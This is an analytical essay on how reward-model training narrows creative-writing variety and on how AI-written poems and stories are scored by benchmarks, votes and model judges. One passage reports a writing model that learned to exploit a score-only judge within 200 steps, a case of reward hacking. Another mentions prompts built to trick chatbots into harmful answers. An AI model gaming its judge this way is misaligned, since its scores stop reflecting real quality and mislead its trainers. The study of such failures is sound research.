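The KL penalty prevents complete collapse in one sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* notes that any output the model could produce before training keeps a nonzero probability, so the model cannot end up producing only one text. But a poem with odds of one in 3.5 billion will still almost never appear.

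*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest average reward would write the cheerful poem every time, even if only 51 per cent of annotators preferred it.

Two poems with exactly equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other, so recording an unranked pair as a tie doesn't by itself remove either poem. But estimated rewards are rarely exactly equal. If the reward model overrates one of two tied poems by 0.2, a β of 0.1 turns even odds into odds of about 7 to 1.

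### Pooling judges who want different things

Annotators who prefer a cheerful poem may be planning a party, while those who reject it may be planning a funeral. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model does not receive as input. It includes who the judge is, their purpose and how they interpret the instructions.

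"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average chance of winning against the other outputs. Voting theorists have long studied an equivalent rule for elections. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any output any reward.

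A Borda count depends on which other outputs are in the comparison. Suppose the developers add a bleak poem, which everybody finds worse than the mournful one:

- 60 per cent of annotators rank the poems cheerful, mournful, bleak;
- 40 per cent rank them mournful, bleak, cheerful.

The cheerful poem beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so it averages 60 per cent. The mournful poem beats the cheerful one only 40 per cent of the time but always beats the bleak one, so it averages 70 per cent. Adding the bleak poem, which nobody ranks first, has therefore moved the higher reward from the cheerful poem to the mournful one, although most annotators still prefer the cheerful one. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the writer now produces the mournful poem about 95 per cent of the time.

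Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about strong minority preferences. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and find information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, a slight nuisance. For the minority, it is extremely valuable. Including the information would produce a greater total benefit, but leaving it out would get a higher Borda count, because a comparison records which answer a user preferred and not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

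The wedding poem W, the funeral poem F and the compromise M show the same loss of information. If half the judges have a wedding in mind and half a funeral, they split evenly on every pair, so all three poems get equal rewards. Averaging the judges' marks put M first, but comparisons don't record that M was a tolerable second choice for both occasions.

One response is to predict a range of possible scores for each output instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which judges had made half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on all the data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. A model that predicted a range, and scored each answer near the bottom of its range, did so for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness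 was slightly lower, at 66.2 per cent compared with 68.2.

This caution makes sense for dangerous answers but could be harmful for poems. A poem that half of its readers love and half dislike has a wide range of scores, so scoring it near the bottom of that range would favour a poem that everybody finds acceptable. The range also does not show whether any individual judge found two poems impossible to rank against each other.

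Another response is to tell the judges which consideration to use when comparing works. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* applies Chang's idea of a covering consideration to chatbots. It argues against training separate reward models for helpfulness and harmfulness and then combining their scores. It proposes that developers instead ask people which response they prefer with respect to one consideration, such as benefiting humanity. A commenter replied that nobody currently has access to that goal. The advice is easier to follow for a wedding poem, where it would remove much of the hidden context. It would not help with two poems that the judges can't rank even for the wedding, because the developers would still fit a single reward to the judges' answers.

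### Evidence that outputs narrow

The formula implies that reward training can greatly reduce variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how varied models' outputs are in practice. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, tested more than 70 language models on 100 of these requests, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

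The researchers used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. Answers with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

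Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and those have a similarity of only about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2 per cent of pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

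Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river and 3.3 per cent to weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. These results contradict the description of two main groups, but the answers still show little variety.

Neither team had a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might also make the same comparison often.

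Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers, and 25 ratings of each of 750 single answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or divided the judges. Any scoring method would show part of this drop, because small errors are more likely to change the order of answers that are close in quality. The drop still matters for training, since a small β magnifies such errors.

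Most preference datasets have far fewer judgements per item, and Jiang and colleagues give three as an example. Three judges cannot split evenly. If each effectively tosses a coin between A and C, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and one work will then seem clearly better.

### How much of the narrowing comes from the reward

Similar outputs could come from the reward, the text models learn from, the examples developers use to teach them to follow instructions, or the wording of a request. Jiang and colleagues leave the causes of this similarity to later research.

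Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the human judgements, arguing that annotators systematically favour typical text because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a dataset in which people had rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each response was by the probability that a base model, one without preference training, gave to its words. More typical responses got higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

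If the reward contains such a bias, then among outputs of equal true quality, each output's probability after training is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. For example, suppose two poems are equally good and the writer starts out twice as likely to produce the more conventional one. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and training makes the conventional poem four times as likely as the other. If α is 0.5 and β is still 0.1, the power is 6, and the conventional poem becomes 64 times as likely.

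Typicality then acts as a tie-breaker, as *Verbalized Sampling* puts it. This matters especially when judges can't rank the works but have to pick a winner. They may go by familiarity, just as Chang's moviegoer fell back on novelty. If they do, the writer will learn to produce more conventional poems.

The measured weights can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of a whole text. The ratings also measured the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers, not the merit of poems. Two equally correct answers may differ in clarity, and if clearer answers are also more typical, some of the apparent bias toward typical answers is a reasonable preference for clarity.

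Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no further training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers expect a request for a distribution to recover more of the variety the model learned before preference training. To score diversity, they subtracted the average similarity between outputs from one and multiplied the result by 100.

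| Task | Ask for one | Ask for a list | Ask for a list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for most of the improvement on poems and jokes, and for more than half of it on stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8 per cent of those answers when asked plainly for up to 100, and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities. Those questions are very different from a request for a poem. In Zhang and colleagues' study, human raters also found poems more varied when the model was asked for probabilities than when it was asked for a plain list.

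Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request. In one version, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. Among answers whose idea they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled, and the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. These results fit the formula, in which training makes unusual outputs rare without removing them, but they do not show what made the outputs rare.

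*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models at each stage of their training after the base model. In one line of models, trained to reason at length before answering, most of the loss of diversity came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. In another line, most of it came during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Later reinforcement learning made the first line's outputs more varied on most tasks, mainly in code and summaries. A third model, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93 per cent of its original diversity.

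The examples a model imitates can therefore matter as much as the reward. *PRISM* (2026) argues similarly that, in reasoning and code, training on one solution per problem misses many valid ones, and that adding more solutions doesn't help if the model still converges on one dominant approach.

The reward cannot be the only cause, because the first line of models had lost most of its variety before preference training began. For poetry, nobody seems to have separated the effect of the reward from the effects of the examples and the prompt. The 98 per cent in the cheerful example is what the standard objective favours if training reaches its optimum, not an estimate of what happened to any particular model.

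### Mixed rewards and forced choices

Some newer methods for creative writing change the reward. Liao and colleagues consider a request for an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has at most 15 words. Their reward model gave 8.9 to a slogan that followed these rules and 9.0 to one that broke them, so training on quality alone would favour the useless slogan.

One method compares several responses to the same request and lowers the reward of every response that breaks a rule until it is below the group's average. In one example, three responses have rewards totalling 19, including 8 for the one that breaks a rule. Subtracting 4 from that response's reward lowers it to 4 and the group's average to 5. Training then makes that response less likely, however well written it is.

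Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on writing quality alone reduced the share of instructions it followed on one test from 83.4 to 80.4 per cent. Training it on the rules alone reduced its writing score from 6.14 to 5.73 out of 10. The mixed method raised both results, to 86.7 per cent and 7.93. A simple average of the two rewards raised them less, to 84.0 per cent and 7.13.

This works because following the rules clearly has priority in such a request. Neither music nor insight has similar priority over the other, so a mixed reward for those two would still need a standard for how much of one makes up for a loss of the other, which the judges may not have.

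In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replace scores with comparisons. They argue that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that people find it more natural to say which of two texts they prefer. Their judge is a language model that writes criteria for each request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card. It then compares each response with another that the model being trained wrote for the same request. The response gets a reward of +2 if the judge selects it and −2 if not.

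Comparisons make the reward less dependent on an unstable scale, and separate criteria for each request deal with some of the problems of unstated purposes. But the judge has to pick one of the two responses. If it finds that A and C cannot be ranked and picks at random, the rewards for both average zero, as they would for a tie. If it picks by some irrelevant feature, such as length, training will reinforce that feature. Wei and colleagues guarded against one such feature, position, by swapping the order of the responses in half of the judge's training examples.

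### Games between poems

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, developers train a preference model that takes two outputs and predicts how often people would choose the first. This avoids giving each output its own score. They then train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of outputs that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix.

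This method can handle majority preferences that run in a circle, like those of the three critics who ranked Ovid, Horace and Tacitus. A Bradley–Terry model has to give the three authors equal rewards and predict an even split for every pair, but a preference model can record that each author beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other just as often. The equilibrium is to choose each author a third of the time, because anyone who always chose the same author would usually lose to an opponent who chose the one most of the critics preferred to it.

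Nash learning also does better than Bradley–Terry on the three poems. Its preference model can represent that A+ beats A 90 per cent of the time and that C wins half the time against each. Any mix that includes A loses to A+ on average, while every mix of A+ and C is an equilibrium. The writer therefore stops producing A and may keep both A+ and C, the maximal poems.

The preference model still cannot mark a pair as unranked. It records 50 per cent for A+ and C, just as it would if they were equally good. To work out that C is not tied with both A and A+, a developer would have to look at all three results together, which the training does not do. Since every mix of A+ and C is an equilibrium, the writer is also free to produce only A+.

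The equilibrium is also very sensitive to small majorities. If 51 per cent of judges chose A+ over C, the only equilibrium would be to produce A+ every time. The cheerful poem, with its 60 per cent majority, would likewise be produced every time. Munos and colleagues include a KL penalty, which weakens this effect, so here too the size of the penalty determines how much variety survives.

### When any good poem will do

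A defender of scalar rewards can accept all of this and reply that most people who ask for a poem want one good poem. A writer that always produces A+ gives its reader a maximal poem, and Sen thinks a reasonable choice requires no more than that. The reader has no reason to complain just because C was equally eligible.

The Borda count supports this reply. Suppose every judge prefers poem X to poem Y, and each judge's preferences are transitive. Any judge who prefers Y to some third poem must then also prefer X to it, so X has the higher average chance of winning. Under the conditions of Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem, X therefore gets the higher reward, and no other poem is preferred by every judge to the one with the highest reward. The reward keeps all the rankings on which the judges agree, although it also contains rankings they did not make. How far real reward models meet this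 standard depends on how accurately they score writing.

Variety can even make a reader who will see only one poem less likely to get the kind they prefer. Suppose the writer can't tell which readers want cheerful poems and which want mournful ones. If it always produces the cheerful poem, 60 per cent of readers get the kind they prefer. If it matches the annotators' split and produces the mournful poem 40 per cent of the time, only 52 per cent do, because it satisfies 60 per cent of the readers who want cheerful poems and 40 per cent of those who want mournful ones.

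The reply fails when readers can choose for themselves. Showing both poems would satisfy everybody, because each reader could take the one they prefer. But a writer that produces the cheerful poem 98 per cent of the time is of little help to a reader who asks for five poems to choose from. All five will be cheerful about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a writer that matches the annotators' split. Trying a different model may not help much either, if Jiang and colleagues are right that models from different companies tend to give similar answers.

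## How AI creative writing is scored

To test whether a model writes well, or whether a reward model can recognise good writing, researchers have to score the writing. The judge is often another language model, because human readers are slow and expensive. The scoring method limits what researchers can learn about pairs of works that are hard to rank.

### Marks, comparisons, lists and rubrics

The simplest method is to score each work separately. In *LLM Review* (2026), GPT-4o gives every science-fiction story a score from 0 to 5 on each of five aspects, including character depth and world-building. Another method is to ask a judge which of two works is better, or to have it rank a whole set. The judge may also follow a rubric, sometimes with new criteria for each request, as in the benchmark WritingBench.

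| Method | What the judge gives | What happens to two works the judge cannot rank |
|---|---|---|
| Separate marks | A number for each work | They tie, or one gets a higher mark anyway |
| Pairwise judgement | The better of two works | A tie if the form allows it, otherwise an arbitrary winner |
| Ranked list | An order for the whole set | One goes above the other |
| Ratings fitted to many pairs | Verdicts that a formula turns into one number per work | Their ratings may be close, which looks like near-equality |
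| Rubric | A mark for each criterion | The weights on the criteria determine the order |

Pairwise verdicts could in principle record a partial ordering, since a judge doesn't have to rank every pair or be transitive. Researchers usually lose this information when they turn the verdicts into ratings. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that asks a language model to compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and discards the pair if the verdicts differ. The method then fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the rest, which the paper says "handles transitivity automatically". The ratings are transitive, but they don't show any circular preferences or small-improvement patterns in the verdicts. Discarding inconsistent verdicts protects against a judge's habit of favouring whichever work comes first. But a judge probably does this most often when two works are hard to rank, so this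 step is likely to remove hard comparisons in particular.

Judgements of creative writing can be hard to interpret even when reviewers are allowed to call a tie. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), human reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts, rating one slightly or clearly better or calling a tie. A language model judging the same pairs agreed with the reviewers on the direction of preference for 63.3 per cent of pairs when the criterion was following instructions, and for 40 per cent when it was creative quality. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.078 for creative quality. The model was fairly consistent, reaching the same verdict on creative quality for 83.3 per cent of pairs when the order of the texts was reversed. Only one person reviewed each pair, so the study did not measure how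 often two people would agree.

A rubric gives each merit a separate mark, and someone can then combine the marks. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined marks from ten model judges, each with its own rubric, to predict the scores of 14 simulated people, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. The judges and simulated people scored answers to general requests, not creative writing. When the target score for each answer came from one randomly chosen simulated person, the best formula explained about 58 per cent of the variation in scores. When the target was the average of all 14, it explained about 70 per cent. Averaging made the scores easier to predict partly because it removed the disagreements between the 14, so the better fit does not show that the formula had learned any one person's taste.

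### Pairs with a clear winner

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark that tests whether automated judges can recognise the better of two texts when neither has obvious mistakes. Two creative writing instructors planned requests in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and 20 language models answered each request five times. An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the answers for serious errors of grammar or fact, or for ignoring the request. Eleven trained annotators then marked answers from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish).

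In the January 2026 version, the result was 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. One text in each pair had clearly better marks, and the researchers tested whether 21 models could pick it out. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of judge | Models tested | Mean accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output a number directly | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% (English) |
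| General language models | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% (English) |
| Reward models that reason before judging | 3 | about 64.6% | 81.8% (English) |

The usual kind of reward model, shown in the first row, did barely better than guessing. The paper's headline figure of 81.8 per cent comes from a single model, which scored 73.3 per cent in Chinese. Another model that reasoned first scored 50.3 per cent in Chinese. Reasoning did not reliably help general language models either, as OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1 per cent in English. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

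The results probably also contain an error. Two unrelated reward models have the same English score in seven of the eight genres, and the same English average, so one row may be a copy of the other. Correcting the average would change the 52.7 per cent by only about a point, unless the correct average is very different.

Accuracy varied widely between genres. One reward model scored 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry and 61.5 per cent on Chinese role-playing. Ying and colleagues conclude that models rely on patterns specific to each genre instead of general principles of good writing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that this genre had only 11 pairs. Random guessing on 11 pairs would produce a score at least as far from 50 per cent as 18.2 per cent is about 7 per cent of the time.

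English scripts are better evidence of a real difference in taste. The scores are consistent with a total of about 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 general language models did worse than chance. Three of them chose the annotators' favourite only 17.4 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score that low or lower about once in 770 attempts, so these models were apparently not guessing but preferred a kind of script that the annotators disliked.

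### How the benchmark leaves out hard comparisons

Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the marks differed by at least one point, and the texts had no irrelevant difference, such as a large gap in length. The length condition was fairly loose. In English, the preferred texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

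Requiring two of three annotators to agree is also a weak condition. If each annotator gives the two texts different marks, at least two must prefer the same text, even if all three are guessing. The condition can exclude a pair only when at least one annotator gives both texts the same mark.

Requiring a gap of one point excludes far more pairs. An annotator who greatly admires poems A and C, the musical one and the insightful one, would probably give each a 3. If the other annotators do the same, the pair is left out, whether they think the poems are equally good or impossible to rank. If the gap is measured between average marks, a pair can still qualify when annotators disagree about which text is better. For example, if two annotators give one text 3 and the other 1, while the third gives them 2 and 3, the averages are 2.67 and 1.67.

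The test therefore leaves out most hard comparisons, so high accuracy on it shows little about how a judge would handle them. Training probably involves many more hard comparisons, because the reward model has to compare outputs from a single writer, which are likely to be closer in quality than texts from 20 different models. The benchmark also doesn't let a judge answer that two texts are unranked, and it counts a reward model as wrong if it gives both the same reward.

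It also cannot test whether models recognise the very best writing. The preferred texts had a median mark of 3, the highest available, so the scale does not separate a publishable poem from a great one. Altman's argument that AI will write a poem that is a 10 depends on someone being able to recognise such a poem.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of these pairs and likewise excludes any with tied scores. Excluding ties is a reasonable way to build a test with an answer key, but two benchmarks that both omit them can appear to confirm each other.

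### What Reddit votes measure

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts, instead of hiring annotators. They treated the story with more upvotes as the better of two written for the same prompt. Their test has 2,480 pairs, and they trained reward models on another 43,827.

To reduce distortions in the comparisons, the researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25 per cent. They required the story with more votes to be the later one, since an earlier story has had longer to collect votes. The preferred story was longer in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

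The best of the trained reward models agreed with the votes 78 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training. Training a reward model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent. Reasoning was associated with better results for the leading reward model on WritingPreferenceBench but worse results here, so it is unclear from these two benchmarks whether reasoning helps a model judge fiction.

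The 25 per cent rule, like the one-point gap, removes close results, but some of the remaining pairs differ by only a few votes. A story with 14 votes, for example, can count as better than one with ten. If 24 voters each chose between two stories by tossing a coin, the split would be at least this uneven about 54 per cent of the time. Pairs with so few votes therefore add noise to the answer key, though pairs with larger counts are more reliable.

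Votes also differ from direct comparisons because a Reddit user can upvote one story without having read the other. They may upvote it because it is funny, because a friend wrote it or because it already has many votes. Visible popularity can matter a lot, as it did for the songs that became hits in only some of Salganik and colleagues' worlds. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social motives affect voting and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When they read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, which are real merits, though a quiet story might have others.

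The researchers also tried several prompts for the untrained judges and used whichever worked best for each family of models. Some prompts told the judge to pick the better story, and others told it to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. These are different covering considerations, so a judge could accurately predict Reddit's favourite while rating the other story as better.

To check that the votes reflect a wider taste, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to select the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people then compared each pair. They chose the highest-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 per cent. This is some evidence that the model had learned a taste that people outside Reddit share. But since people often disagreed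 with the model even about the two extremes, its ordering of the 62 stories in between is unlikely to mean much to readers.

### Ninety poems in reverse order

The choice of judges can reverse the result. For *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015) collected 90 short contemporary poems by people, in three groups of 30 that they called Good, Medium and Bad. The Good poems came from *Poetry*, a prestigious American magazine, and the Medium poems came from small online magazines that paid between $5 and $10 a poem. The Bad poems came from a forum for beginners, and no moderator there had praised them.

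They then hired people online, without requiring expertise, to rate the poems. Each person saw one of four questionnaires, and each poem received 20 responses to each questionnaire. Every quality had one positive and one negative statement, which together gave a score from −4 to +4.

| Rating | Good | Medium | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Resemblance to other poems | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
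| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The raters scored the beginners' poems highest and the poems from *Poetry* lowest, though they found the *Poetry* poems more novel. Lamb and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain this pattern, since random answers would have given the groups similar scores. They suspected that the professional poems were too difficult for untrained readers, so they repeated the test with children's poems. The ranking was no longer reversed, but the raters also didn't reliably distinguish good poems from bad ones.

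Two of the questionnaires asked about quality in the same words. The Bad poems scored 1.17 points higher than the Good ones in the first and 0.55 points higher in the second, but the second difference was not statistically significant. The gap between these results may be due to chance. But the first questionnaire also asked whether the poem resembled others, and the second whether it was new, so the other statements may have changed what people meant by a good poem.

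The researchers admit that place of publication is a debatable measure of a poem's quality, because editors have their own tastes and biases. The raters ranked the three groups in the opposite order from the editors. Hume would say that the editors had more practice and had made more comparisons. His answer is plausible for beginners' poems that experienced moderators found clumsy. It is less obviously right for poems from the small magazines, which the raters did not score significantly higher than those from *Poetry*.

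Experts do not rank everything consistently either. In *Evaluating digital poetry*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2016) asked graduate students in experimental digital media to judge recent digital poems. The students largely agreed on the best and worst poems but disagreed about the others.

### Language models judge the same poems

Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, gave the 90 poems to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. They showed each model 15 poems at a time, five from each group, and asked it to score them from 1 to 5 and rank them by merit. They repeated this with 100 different sets and averaged the results. Claude's ranking for quality had a correlation of 0.87 with the prestige of where the poems were published (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with −0.33 for the human raters. The models were also consistent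 when they judged the same 15 poems ten times.

This shows that the models could reproduce the editors' distinctions much better than untrained readers could, but it is weaker evidence that the models could recognise good poetry. The prompt asked them to list each poem by author and title, so they apparently knew who had written it. They may have recognised the names of established poets, or even the poems themselves, which had been in print for about ten years.

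Claude also gave suspiciously similar answers to different questions. Sawicki and colleagues asked it in one prompt how different each poem was from poems it had seen before, and in another how similar it was. The resulting rankings should have been roughly opposite, but the Good poems had the highest average position for both questions and the Bad poems the lowest. Claude seems to have ranked the poems by a general impression of merit, whatever the question. If so, asking it to mark several criteria separately might not reveal the trade-offs between them.

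The list also forces an order on poems that the judge may have been unable to separate. Whole marks from 1 to 5 leave at least 15 tied pairs among 15 poems, even when the marks are spread as evenly as possible. Sawicki and colleagues chose lists partly because a model that must rank the poems cannot default to a middle mark. Ranking can show preferences that marks hide, but it can also place one poem above another when the judge has no preference between them.

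The study has no evidence about which poem is best within a group, as its authors note. The 90 poems form 4,005 pairs, and in 1,305 of these both poems come from the same group. The study has no answer key for those 1,305 pairs, which include every pair of poems from *Poetry*.

### A taste written into the prompt

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write stories of about 1,000 words. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, served as the expert judge, and the prompt described its criteria. A great story must be logically coherent and technically sound. Clichés, explicit philosophical musings and overwrought writing generally count against a story. The criteria favour no particular idea or theme, because almost any idea can work if the writer handles it well.

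These instructions settle much of the ordering in advance. If critics are divided over two stories, one with a long passage of philosophical reflection and one without, the prompt gives the judge a reason to choose the one without. With the opposite instruction, it might choose the other, and nothing in the study would show which instruction was right. Being neutral about themes is also a value judgement. A critic who thinks a story about a nation's guilt can be greater than an equally polished story about a lost umbrella would reject it.

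The prompt rules against clichés, but the judge must still determine whether a particular story is full of them, and readers can check its answer. The judge must also decide how much a cliché matters compared with a gap in the plot, because the prompt doesn't specify this. Its verdicts on that trade-off come partly from unwritten preferences that Claude acquired in training.

It was reasonable for the prompt to state a taste, because the experiment tested ways to train a model with fewer expert judgements and needed a consistent target to compare them against. A magazine editor can reasonably state a taste too, and anyone can read a prompt and object to it. But the final score does not measure literary merit in general. Training directly on the judge's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100, which means that the stories came much closer to what this judge, with this prompt, scores highly.

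The scores are also less precise than the prompt requires. Even differences of one or two points are supposed to be meaningful, but when Claude graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points. If one story deserves two points more than another by the judge's own standard, and the errors follow a bell curve, grading each story once would put them in the right order only about 62 per cent of the time. Getting the order right 95 per cent of the time would take about 28 grades per story. Averaging that many grades would reliably show which story the judge rates higher, but not whether that story is better independently of the judge's taste.

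Longer training led to mode collapse, in which the model writes much the same thing each time, and Ye and Benton stopped the training by hand before the collapse went too far. We would expect this collapse from the earlier formula, since they used no KL penalty.

The judge's written comments were more useful than its scores. When the researchers trained a cheaper judge to predict only the scores, the writing model learned to exploit it within 200 steps. Cheaper judges that learned from the comments were much more robust. Comments can include details that a single score omits, such as a story's fine ending and dull middle. These judges still produced a single number for training.

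### What a rank on a leaderboard means

Leaderboards rank models, not individual works. According to *best llms for writing*, a page by EVY, which sells an AI writing tool, Claude Opus 4.7 led the EQ-Bench Creative Writing leaderboard in April 2026 with an Elo rating of 2,216. GPT-5.5 had 2,024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1,991.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula as Bradley–Terry on a different scale. On the standard scale, a lead of d points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Opus 4.7's lead of 192 points over GPT-5.5 would mean that the judge prefers its work about 75 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's lead of 33 points over Sonnet 4.6 would mean only about 55 per cent. The three models are in consecutive places on the list, although the first gap is much larger than the second.

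A win rate of 75 per cent is an average over the leaderboard's prompts and judges. It does not imply that the leading model is better at sonnets, or that its best work is better than its rival's best. Suppose one model always writes poems worth 7 out of 10, while another writes a 10 one time in five and a 5 otherwise. The steady model wins 80 per cent of comparisons, which would put it about 240 Elo points ahead. But a reader looking for a great poem would do better with the lower-rated model, because ten poems from it have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one 10.

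Different models can also lead on different criteria. In NC-Bench's February 2026 tables for tests with detailed writing rules, ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash ranks first on *AI-ism word frequency*, which checks for words that AI models overuse, with 66.2 per cent. GPT-5 is second with 62.5. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks first on *Sentence opener variety* with 98.4 per cent, but none of the top three models for sentence openings is among the first 18 for avoiding overused words. On these two criteria alone, then, neither Seed 1.6 Flash nor Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks above the other. An overall ranking would have to weigh overused words against repetitive sentence openings, and a model could do well on both criteria and still write dull stories.

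### A test for works that cannot be ranked

Researchers could look for unranked pairs by turning the small-improvement argument into an experiment. They would need two very different poems, A and C, that a judge finds hard to rank, and a slightly better version of A, called A+. A good editor could revise A to produce A+, or the researchers could spoil one line of a finished poem and use the damaged version as A and the original as A+. The judge would then compare all three pairs and say whether the first poem is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be ranked.

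Suppose a judge prefers A+ to A 75 per cent of the time and splits evenly between A and C. If the judge's verdicts fit Bradley–Terry ratings, A+ should also beat C 75 per cent of the time. A judge who doesn't rank C against either A or A+ may still split evenly between A+ and C. With 100 independent judgements of A+ against C, a cut-off of 63 wins for A+ would distinguish the two cases, with less than a 1 per cent chance of mistaking either for the other.

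The researchers would have to analyse each judge separately, because a group split between people who firmly prefer A and people who firmly prefer C could give the same totals as a group in which nobody could rank the poems. They can put the same question to a language model many times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. A person would remember the poems, so the researchers should give each person many different triples instead.

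A harder problem is that A and A+ are nearly identical, which makes the better line easy to spot. A judge comparing A+ with C may not notice the same improvement, even if the poems do have an exact ranking. Researchers could address this by comparing C with a series of progressively better versions of A. If A and C are equal but the judge is unsure, later versions should win more often. If A and C are unranked, the judge may continue to say that the poems cannot be ranked even after several clear improvements, before one version wins. As a control, researchers could ask the same judge which of two very different texts has more words, a question that always has an answer. This would show how much accuracy the judge loses just because the texts are so different.

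The test could show whether a judge's verdicts fit on a single scale, which anyone who trains a model on a scalar reward needs to know. Testing a scalar reward model itself would be pointless, since its verdicts always fit on a single scale. Someone who thinks that every pair of poems has a ranking could still reject a clear result by replying that the judge had misjudged several versions in a row.

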